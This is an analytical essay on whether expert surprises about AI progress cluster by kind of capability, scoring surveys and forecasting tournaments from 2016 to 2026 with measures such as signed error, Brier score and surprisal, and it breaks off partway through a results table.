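# Do expert surprises about AI progress cluster in particular kinds of capability?

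## What counts as an expert surprise and how to measure it

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach a specified ability, or how likely they are to do so by a given date. Researchers collect these estimates through surveys, tournaments and standing panels, and enough of the target dates have passed to compare the estimates with what happened. The comparison matters for AI safety because safety measures have to be ready before the abilities they guard against arrive, so someone has to estimate when that will be.

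Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress by wide margins. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

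Laundry folding has taken longer to automate than experts forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016. Their median forecast was 5.6 years, or until about the start of 2022, for a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. Nearly five years after that date, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described a purpose-built robot that folds towels at 68% of a human worker's throughput.

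Whether errors like these cluster in particular kinds of ability or fall more or less at random depends a good deal on what counts as a surprise. They would cluster if, for example, AI progress came earlier than experts expected in mathematics and later than they expected in manual tasks.

### Wrong dates, low probabilities and unasked questions

People use "surprise" to mean three different things. The simplest is a forecast that gets the date wrong. Forecasters name a milestone, such as folding laundry as well as a person, and say when they expect a machine to reach it. The surprise is early if the capability arrives before the forecast date, and late if it hasn't arrived by then.

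The error in a forecast's date is a different measure of surprise from the probability the forecaster gave the outcome, though large errors and low probabilities often go together. Suppose two people both give 2035 as their median estimate for when AI will win olympiad gold. One is very unsure and leaves a 15% chance that it happens by 2025, while the other is confident and leaves 1%. When it happens in 2025, both dates are wrong by ten years, but the confident forecaster should be far more surprised.

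Some surprises involve abilities that nobody thought to forecast. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones, from poker to pop songs, but none concerned breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. A tally of forecasts misses these surprises because there is no date or probability to score. They also only ever involve abilities that arrive, since nobody notices when an ability they never asked about fails to appear.

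The same few years of AI progress can count as a surprise under one of these meanings but not another. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, concluded that progress in language models (systems that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it) surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay on the 2016 survey, judged the forecasts for all 32 milestones together to be "just right". Both conclusions can be true, because forecasts can be accurate on average even when language progresses faster than predicted and something else progresses more slowly.

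### Four measures

For dates, the simplest measure is the signed error:

signed error = actual date − forecast date

The error is negative if a capability arrives earlier than forecast and positive if it arrives later. In December 2026 the error for laundry folding was at least +4.9 years, and it will grow until a machine can do the task. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, which would make the error about −27 years.

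Years are a poor unit when forecasts differ in length. Being five years late nearly doubles the wait on a 5.6-year forecast, but adds little more than a tenth to the 43.4 years that the 2016 respondents gave for routine, publishable mathematical research. Hence the ratio error:

ratio error = actual waiting time ÷ forecast waiting time

The timing error in a forecast can be measured by dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait, with both counted from the day of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the timing was exactly right, and a ratio below 1 means the capability arrived early. The ratio for laundry is already 1.9 and will keep rising until the forecast is met. The Millennium problem was forecast to take about 29 years and, if the solution holds up, took under two, a ratio of 0.06.

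Probabilities need a different treatment. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

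Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, used the ratio error and the Brier score together. Levermore scored what the 2016 researchers' dates implied for early 2023 at 0.19. Lengthening or shortening every forecast wait by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, so the researchers had the overall pace about right at that point. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31, which hints that the researchers also had some idea of which areas would move first, although that figure comes from a single random shuffle.

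These scores look more exact than they are. In the 2016 survey, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot observe whether a lab could do this, so Levermore counted public achievements instead and judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

For a single startling event, surprisal is the better measure:

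surprisal = −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and surprisal is measured in bits. The result of a fair coin flip has a surprisal of 1 bit. The superforecasters gave 2.3% to an olympiad gold by 2025, which is a surprisal of about 5.4 bits, a little more than that of correctly calling five coin flips in a row. The domain experts gave it 8.6%, or about 3.5 bits. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the maximum of 1. A forecast of 0.1% would have had a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the superforecasters' score, but a surprisal of about 10 bits. The Brier maximum is useful over a long list of questions because it limits how much one reckless answer can affect the average.

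All of this assumes that stated forecasts reflect what experts believe, but the wording of a question can change the forecast. Levermore notes that when researchers in 2016 were asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a Top 40 song, the median answer was in 10 years. When respondents were asked for the probability within 10 years, the median was 27.5%. If AI had produced such a song at the ten-year mark, the surprise would have been 1 bit under the first wording and 1.9 bits under the second. Grace and colleagues found such effects in all their prediction questions and averaged the answers to the two wordings.

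### Why a good forecaster still gets surprises

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Each event that does is a surprise of 3.3 bits, even though nothing was wrong with the forecast.

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster names, for each of 32 milestones, the date by which it has a 10% chance of being reached, about three of the milestones will be reached by those dates. If the milestones are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will be, so a single early arrival is weak evidence against a forecaster. Stronger evidence would be more surprise on average than the forecaster's own probabilities imply. Someone who correctly gives each of many events a 10% chance should average about 0.47 bits of surprise per question.

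AI milestones are not independent, however. A better training method or a larger computer can improve essays, code and mathematics at the same time, so ten milestones that arrive early may reflect one misjudgement about the pace of the whole field. A run of misses is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, and the olympiad result alone is weaker still.

### Whose forecasts

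"Experts" covers at least four groups, and they do not err alike.

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues drew on 352 machine learning researchers, 21% of the conference authors contacted. Their forecasts for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people varied widely. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave an even chance of this within 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America gave an even chance within 74. Field of study seems to matter little by comparison, at least for that question. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh found median dates of 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts, against 2057 in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

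Subject specialists have direct knowledge of the task or the risk, while superforecasters may have neither and rely on general skill at judging probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across 38 near-term questions on AI, climate, weapons and energy. The specialists did better on the olympiad question, where they gave the actual outcome nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did.

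That order does not always hold. In a spring 2026 panel, superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts for when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

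Company leaders differ from other experts because they see unreleased systems and have products to sell. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Their employees are also optimistic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

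The same event can surprise one group of experts and happen roughly when another group expected it. Pooling their forecasts would produce an average that nobody held, and a change in who answered could look like a change in how well experts forecast.

### What clustering would mean

Surprises cluster if the share of forecasts that miss in a given direction is higher for one kind of task than for others. Measuring that share requires counting all the forecasts people made, including the accurate ones. Suppose forecasters date 40 language milestones and 8 robotics milestones, and a quarter of each arrive early. A list of notable early surprises would then show ten from language and two from robotics, which would look like clustering even though the rate is the same for both.

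Famous cases are a bad sample because they leave out the many forecasts that are dull and roughly correct. In October 2026, Todd checked five personal forecasts and found that three fell inside their stated ranges and two were much too slow. Both misses were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to score and compare AI systems. One was FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September 2026. Someone who heard only about FrontierMath would think the five forecasts were much worse than they were.

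Forecast dates also bias the count of surprises. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to match top performers on the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 33.8 years, or about 2050. That milestone can arrive early at any time before then, but it cannot be late until 2050. Laundry folding was forecast for 2022, so it could already be late. Some of the contrast between early mathematics and late robotics would therefore appear in 2026 even if forecasters were equally good at both. Scoring every forecast on the same date, by the probability it gave to what had happened by then, corrects for this. A forecast that gave a milestone a 5% chance of arriving by 2026 scores 4.3 bits of surprise if it has arrived and 0.07 if it has not, so the total also includes milestones that, as expected, have not arrived.

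Comparing surprises across kinds of task requires choosing the kinds in advance. Otherwise, one could draw the categories around the forecasts that missed. Seven kinds are enough, but forecasters have covered them unevenly, as the 2016 milestones show.

| Kind of task | What belongs in it | 2016 milestones, with median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Games and single scientific problems | Board and video games; one well-defined problem, such as predicting a protein's shape | World Series of Poker, 3.6 years; StarCraft 2, 6 years |
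| Language | Writing, translating, answering questions | High-school history essay, 9.6 years; *New York Times* best-seller, 33 years |
| Mathematics | School contests through to open research problems | Putnam contest, 33.8 years; publishable research, 43.4 years |
| Code | Writing and repairing software | Simple algorithms in Python, 8.2 years |
| Physical work | Robots and driving | Laundry, 5.6 years; assembling any LEGO set, 8.4 years |
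| Dangerous abilities | Hacking, help with weapons, deceiving people | None |
| Real-world effects | Changes outside the test, such as revenue, productivity or jobs | None |

Some abilities fit more than one category. A program that breaks into a bank is code, but it belongs with the dangerous abilities because its harm is why people forecast it. Whether a machine could drive a truck is a question about physical work, while how many drivers have lost their jobs is a question about real-world effects. The ability and the job losses can come decades apart, and a forecaster may be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

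## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began the widest record of dated forecasts across these kinds of task with its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). It asked AI researchers to forecast the same 32 milestones in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so we can see how the forecasts turned out and how they changed as AI improved. A fourth survey followed in December 2024.

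The respondents had all published recently at leading AI conferences or journals. There were 352 in 2016 and 738 in the summer of 2022. In October 2023 the pool grew from two publication venues to six, and 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those who received an invitation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that authors from the four new venues answered much like the rest, so the change of sample matters little. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 1,580 respondents to the December 2024 survey, whose results came out in September 2026.

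The forecasts for single milestones are less firm than those totals suggest, because each respondent saw only four milestones, chosen at random. In 2016, that meant no more than 44 answers per milestone, split evenly between two wordings of the question. The 2016 dates for laundry or the Putnam contest therefore come from about 22 people per wording. By 2023, each milestone had around 250 estimates.

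Every milestone question defined "feasible" and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to attempt the task. That instruction causes little trouble for essays or code, which labs have every reason to attempt, but more for games. A company that sells coding assistants gains almost nothing by training the world's best Angry Birds player. If no such player exists, the task may be hard, or no well-funded lab may have tried it. If labs just haven't tried, the milestone is feasible and the forecast may have been fine, but anyone grading from public results will count the milestone as late.

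### How the wording moves the date

Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The two sets of answers often differ, although they should describe the same beliefs.

In 2016, the half of respondents who named years gave AI an even chance of writing a high-school history essay by 2023. The half who gave probabilities put the chance at only 25% within ten years. AI was writing such essays by 2023, which matched the first group's forecast exactly but was an early surprise of more than 2 bits for the second group.

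The laundry forecasts have the same problem in the other direction. Respondents who named years were 90% sure that a laundry-folding machine would exist by mid-2026, while those who gave probabilities were 55% sure. The machine's absence is a late surprise of 3.3 bits on the first set of answers and 1.2 bits on the second.

According to AI Impacts, respondents consistently give later forecasts when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. Levermore checked ten of the 2016 milestones and found this effect in only five. Three showed no difference and two showed the reverse. The gap is large for the broader question of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents who named years gave an even chance of this within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

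Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. In 2016, some respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this should happen no later than when machines can do every task. But the pooled forecasts were 2061 for all tasks and 2138 for all occupations. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

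Asterisk suggests that many respondents had no settled view and produced one on the spot, as people do in opinion polls when a small change of wording shifts the result. The 2023 survey gives this some support, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would outperform people at everything. Although the respondents are experts in building AI, most had apparently spent little time forecasting it.

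A published date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. For example, the 2016 forecast for publishable mathematical theorems appears as 2066 in accounts that use the median among people who named years, and as 43.4 years, or about 2060, in accounts that pool both wordings. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

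### The 2016 milestones ten years on

The ten-year mark passed in mid-2026, so the probabilities from 2016 can now be compared with events. In the table, the 2016 and 2022 dates are median estimates of when the chance would reach 50%, and the percentage is the median from the 2016 respondents who gave probabilities.

| Kind of task | Milestone | 2016 date | 2016 chance by mid-2026 | 2022 date | Has AI done it? |
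|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 70% | 2027 | Yes, 2019 |
| Games | Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | 2025 | Not by June 2023 |
| Games | Beat the best Angry Birds players on new levels | 2020 | 90% | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Games | Match a novice at a random computer game after ten minutes | 2026 | 25% | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |
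| Language | Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a person | 2026 | 65% | 2027 | Disputed; 2022 at the earliest |
| Language | Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | Yes, 2022 |
| Language | High-grade history essay for high school | 2023 | 25% | 2025 | Yes, by 2023 |
| Language | Novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2046 | 1% | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |
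| Music | Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 27.5% | 2029 | Not by June 2023 |
| Music | Song that listeners take for a particular artist's | 2026 | 60% | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Mathematics | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | 2027 | Yes, judging by olympiad results |
| Mathematics | Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 5% | 2037 | In substance, 2026; disputed |
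| Code | Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 50% | 2027 | Yes, 2022 |
| Code | Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 50% | 2025 | Yes, 2021 |
| Physical work | Fold laundry like a clothing-store employee | 2022 | 55% | 2027 | No |
| Physical work | Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 57.5% | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Physical work | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 30% | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |

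Entries marked "Not by June 2023" reflect Asterisk's verdict as of that month only. More than three years of fast progress followed, and some of those entries, especially the songs, may well have changed.

Several verdicts are debatable even where the facts are clear. Asterisk dates human-level transcription to 2022 when grading the 2016 forecasts but lists it as unmet when grading the 2022 ones. The theorem milestone requires an AI to work "routinely and autonomously" and to choose what to prove. Planned Obsolescence (2026), scoring one forecaster's predictions for that year, first concluded that AI could produce a paper for a top mathematics journal. Readers objected that AI still could not explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided. Planned Obsolescence then changed its verdict to "ambiguous", though it said the prediction had been beaten "in spirit". The evidence for the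 Putnam milestone is indirect but strong, since several AI systems got full marks at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The forecasts about songs and the novel are hard to grade for a different reason. Respondents forecast when a work would be *good enough* to chart, and nobody can observe that directly. Whether a song enters the Top 40 depends on promotion and fame as well as quality, so a grader who waits for a hit will probably date the ability too late.

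The 2016 milestone for games, which allows ten minutes of practice on a game picked at random, is also hard to judge. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed the following month in about 50 hours of play. These results are impressive for systems that had no special training for the games, but they don't settle whether the milestone has been met.

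Scoring every milestone at the ten-year mark avoids the bias from comparing short forecasts with long ones. The two mathematics milestones are the largest surprises in the table, at 4.3 bits each, because respondents gave each a 5% chance. The theorem results came in the summer of 2026, which is close enough to the ten-year mark because the definition of "feasible" allows a year. The essay scores 2 bits and Python 1 bit. Among milestones running later than forecast, laundry scores 1.2 bits. Angry Birds would score 3.3 bits if it is still unmet, though it is unclear whether anyone has seriously tried.

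So the mathematics forecasts were worse than the laundry forecast, as well as longer-range. But Putnam problems and research theorems draw on much the same ability, so they don't count as two independent surprises.

### Two gradings from 2023

In early 2023, Levermore graded the 2016 forecasts and counted ten of the 32 milestones as met, compared with about nine expected from the respondents' forecasts. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than forecast, and games and robotics more slowly.

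A constant 50% forecast, which would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, is too easy a benchmark for the researchers' score of 0.19. A forecaster who knew that about nine milestones would be met, but not which nine, could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. By this comparison, the researchers were good at judging the total but only slightly better than uninformed at predicting which milestones would be met.

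Levermore's scoring method may have slightly understated the researchers' accuracy. The Python forecast, for example, gave 10% at three years and 50% at ten, but Levermore counted it as 10% at the 5.5-year mark instead of something in between. Levermore estimates that shortcuts like this made the score 5 to 10% worse. Correcting for them would improve it to about 0.17 or 0.18, still not far from 0.22.

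Asterisk graded the same forecasts by date, using the respondents who named years, and counted six milestones early and six late. The early ones were:

- writing Python
- transcribing speech
- rebuilding a filmed scene from a new angle
- answering open-ended questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining a program's moves in a game.

None of these involves winning a game or moving a physical object. Seven milestones were actually late by the dates printed in the essay, not counting one that missed by half a year. Three are games (StarCraft, Angry Birds and beating novices at Atari after 20 minutes of practice) and one is laundry. The other three are phone banking, simple factual questions and sorting lists.

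Of the 13 misses in total, all four in games and physical work were late, while six of the other nine were early and three were late. If the six early and seven late labels were assigned at random, those four would all be late about one time in 20. This result is only suggestive, because the sample is small, the milestones are not independent, and the grouping follows a pattern that Levermore had already noticed in the results.

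The respondents' ranges were more accurate than their dates. Asterisk found that only one outcome fell outside the 90% limits. Respondents had been 90% sure that AI would master Angry Birds by 2022, and it had not. Laundry has since become the second, because its 90% date passed in mid-2026 without AI mastering the task.

### The same answers six years later

The 2022 survey repeated the milestone questions word for word, with mostly new respondents. When Asterisk graded the forecasts in June 2023, it found that nine milestones had arrived early and none late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

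The count of nine tasks early and none late is weaker evidence of forecasting failure than it seems. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so in June 2023 no task could yet have been late, and any task AI had done had to count as early. The eight that fell outside the stated range are much better evidence of a real failure.

AI had already met some of those milestones before respondents answered. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 predicted that milestone for 2027. Perhaps they assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI could already do, and so read the question as harder than it was. Asterisk tests this explanation against five milestones that ChatGPT met a few months after the survey closed. Respondents had no such reason to misread those questions, yet their median forecasts ranged from four to ten years.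 They also predicted the order of milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected milestones and how soon AI reached them.

Asterisk argues that the 2016 survey looks much more accurate than its near-copy from 2022 because respondents say how far away an ability feels rather than predict a date. "About five years" is a natural way to say that a problem is hard but people are making progress on it, and it sounds equally sensible in either year. If the ability then arrives in 2022 or 2023, the 2016 respondents look prescient and the 2022 respondents look foolish, although both gave the same answer.

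Comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys is one way to test this. The predicted dates would have stayed the same if respondents had firm dates in mind and learned nothing new, but would have moved six years later if respondents always predicted the same number of years away. The median shift was three years later, halfway between the two.

That average hides a sharp difference between near and distant milestones:

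| Wait given in 2016 | Milestones | Average wait in 2016 | Average wait in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years or less | 9 | 4.8 years | 4.2 years |
| Exactly ten years | 15 | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| Thirty years or more | 3 | 38.3 years | 10 years |

For the nearest milestones, the predicted wait barely changed between 2016 and 2022. For those forecast to be ten years away in 2016, it shortened, but by less than the six years that had passed. The predicted waits for the three most distant milestones (Putnam, theorems and the novel) fell sharply, though each 2016 figure came from only about 22 people. Many of the medians were round numbers. Fifteen of the 32 medians in 2016 were exactly ten years, and 16 in 2022 were exactly five.

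Slow progress could justify part of this. If laundry folding made little progress between 2016 and 2022, a sensible forecaster should have moved the date later. That can't explain poker, where the forecast date moved eight years later even though a program had already reached the milestone.

The habit of answering "five years" for every task that seems close can produce errors in both directions, even if respondents have no particular bias about language or robots. Their forecasts will be too late for essays if language models are about to improve, and too early for laundry if robots are not. The errors would then cluster by kind of task only because progress differed between kinds of task and respondents failed to foresee the difference.

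### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and forecasts moved sharply. Grace and colleagues report that 21 of the 32 milestone dates became earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because the surveys were 14 months apart, the average expected wait for a milestone fell by about 2.2 years. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

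Still, of the 18 milestones from the 2016 survey that Grace and colleagues compared across all three surveys, 15 had later predicted dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Among occupations, the predicted dates for surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson were later than in 2016, while the date for AI researcher was earlier.

The shift after ChatGPT was also uneven across kinds of task. Among respondents who named years, forecasts for seven milestones changed by a statistically significant amount, all toward earlier dates. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 32. Five of the seven milestones concerned language or speech, and the largest shifts among these were for the bestselling novel (about six years earlier) and questions with no settled answer (five years). The other two were the filmed scene and, more oddly, the 5 km robot race. Forecasts for laundry, LEGO, StarCraft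 and Angry Birds hardly changed.

The forecast for when AI would prove publishable theorems also barely moved, with an estimated change of about a tenth of a year. The uncertainty is roughly seven years either way, so the true change could be much larger. But there is no sign that researchers who had just seen language models beat their forecasts expected the same in mathematics, where a larger surprise soon followed.

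The 2023 survey made this contrast plainer by adding seven milestones, for a total of 39. The new ones included solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, which was the closest the surveys had come to asking about a dangerous ability. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. The six exceptions were wiring a house, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine learning paper, writing one, proving publishable theorems and solving the open mathematics problem. Respondents expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could do either of the mathematical tasks.

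In 2023, researchers put a solution to the open problem 27 years away, at about 2050, according to VentureBeat. Todd reports that the median forecast in December 2024 was about 2054. The four-year difference could be an artefact of different ways of pooling answers, but the forecast had certainly not moved earlier. By December 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at that July's olympiad. A Millennium Prize problem was apparently solved in September 2026, less than three years after researchers first answered the question, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

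## Forecasting tournaments and panels that have been scored

The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys weren't rewarded for accuracy, and few had thought much about dates. Tournaments and standing panels try to address both problems by recruiting people who take forecasting seriously and often paying them for accuracy. They also ask questions whose answers a grader can look up, such as the best score on a particular benchmark on a given date. These questions are narrower because they use a test score as a proxy for an ability.

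Six of these records now have enough outcomes to score. Some show AI moving faster than forecast and others show it moving slower, partly because the questions covered different things and partly because the forecasters were very different people.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Forecasters predicted outcomes from six months to more than six years ahead and could win prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) compared those answers with the pooled forecast when each question closed.

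Each forecast gave a probability distribution over possible outcomes, so Prieto could record the percentile at which the real outcome fell. If forecasters have no bias, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If they tend to expect too little progress, outcomes should cluster near the top. Prieto found no sign of clustering at either end across all 69 questions.

Prieto split the questions into four groups and found that the overall result looked clean because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of new research papers. They were also slightly too high on economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

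Prieto doubted that all of these questions were about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Counts of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. So the overestimates are poor evidence that AI progressed slowly in any area, but the underestimates on benchmarks don't have this problem.

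The forecasts weren't very good in either direction. About 70% of them beat a guess that treated every outcome in the range as equally likely, and their average score was well below the average for Metaculus questions in general. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

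### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Two benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tested vision. One measured how well systems recognise actions in short videos, and the other measured robustness, which is how well a system labels images altered to fool it.

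| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Image robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The large errors were in mathematics and language. Progress on video was slightly faster than forecast, and progress on robustness was slightly slower. Steinhardt found the robustness result worrying because robustness is closer to a safety property than to a capability, but the gap was only four points and fell within the forecasters' own range, so it can't support a strong conclusion.

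Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* points out that the paper reporting the 50.3% score on MATH, by a model called Minerva, came out one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed two days earlier.

That doesn't excuse the forecasters, who had treated any score above 20% as extremely unlikely. They were too sure that scores wouldn't rise sharply on a test few people had yet tried to beat. Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions, and the prizes came to only about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt also paid a well-regarded group, Samotsvety, to forecast the MATH score for 2026 using software without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

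In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the forecasts he had made in July 2022 for June 2023. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, so both were within the middle half of his predicted range. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly for the second year in a row.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, concludes from this that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. That may be right, but it rests on two benchmarks, and one of the researchers was Steinhardt, who had just seen the first year's forecasts turn out wrong. The July forecasts were also made a few weeks after Minerva came out, when the hardest part of forecasting MATH was already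 over.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament, known as XPT, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes.

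The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group assigned to AI's actual results on four tests. One of them, QuALITY, consists of questions about long passages of text.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance of progress at least that fast, a forecaster with no bias would average about 50%. Over four independent questions, such a forecaster would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand. The four questions are far from independent, but the superforecasters' figures are still hard to explain as bad luck.

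The experts' advantage may also rest on very few people. Hadshar reports that between five and nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions on general AI. If a similar number answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusual forecasters could have shifted the result.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

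The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. This makes expertise a less convincing explanation for the AI result. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or they may have had the usual enthusiasm for their own field, which happened to bring their forecasts closer to the outcome.

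Forecasters also underestimated spending on AI. In forecasts collected by Planned Obsolescence, the two groups predicted that the largest training run (the computation that produces a new model) would cost only about $100 million to $180 million in 2030. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* found that the forecast for the most expensive run by 2024 was already wrong in 2023, which means it was too low, since a maximum can only rise over time. The Metaculus crowd had erred in the other direction on computing, but its questions were about supercomputers and chips rather than how much companies would spend.

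### The AI 2025 survey

The newsletter and website AI Digest ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asking where eight indicators would stand at the end of 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly through social media and mailing lists, and were fairly junior. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which made them far more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

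Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Question | Level respondents saw | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
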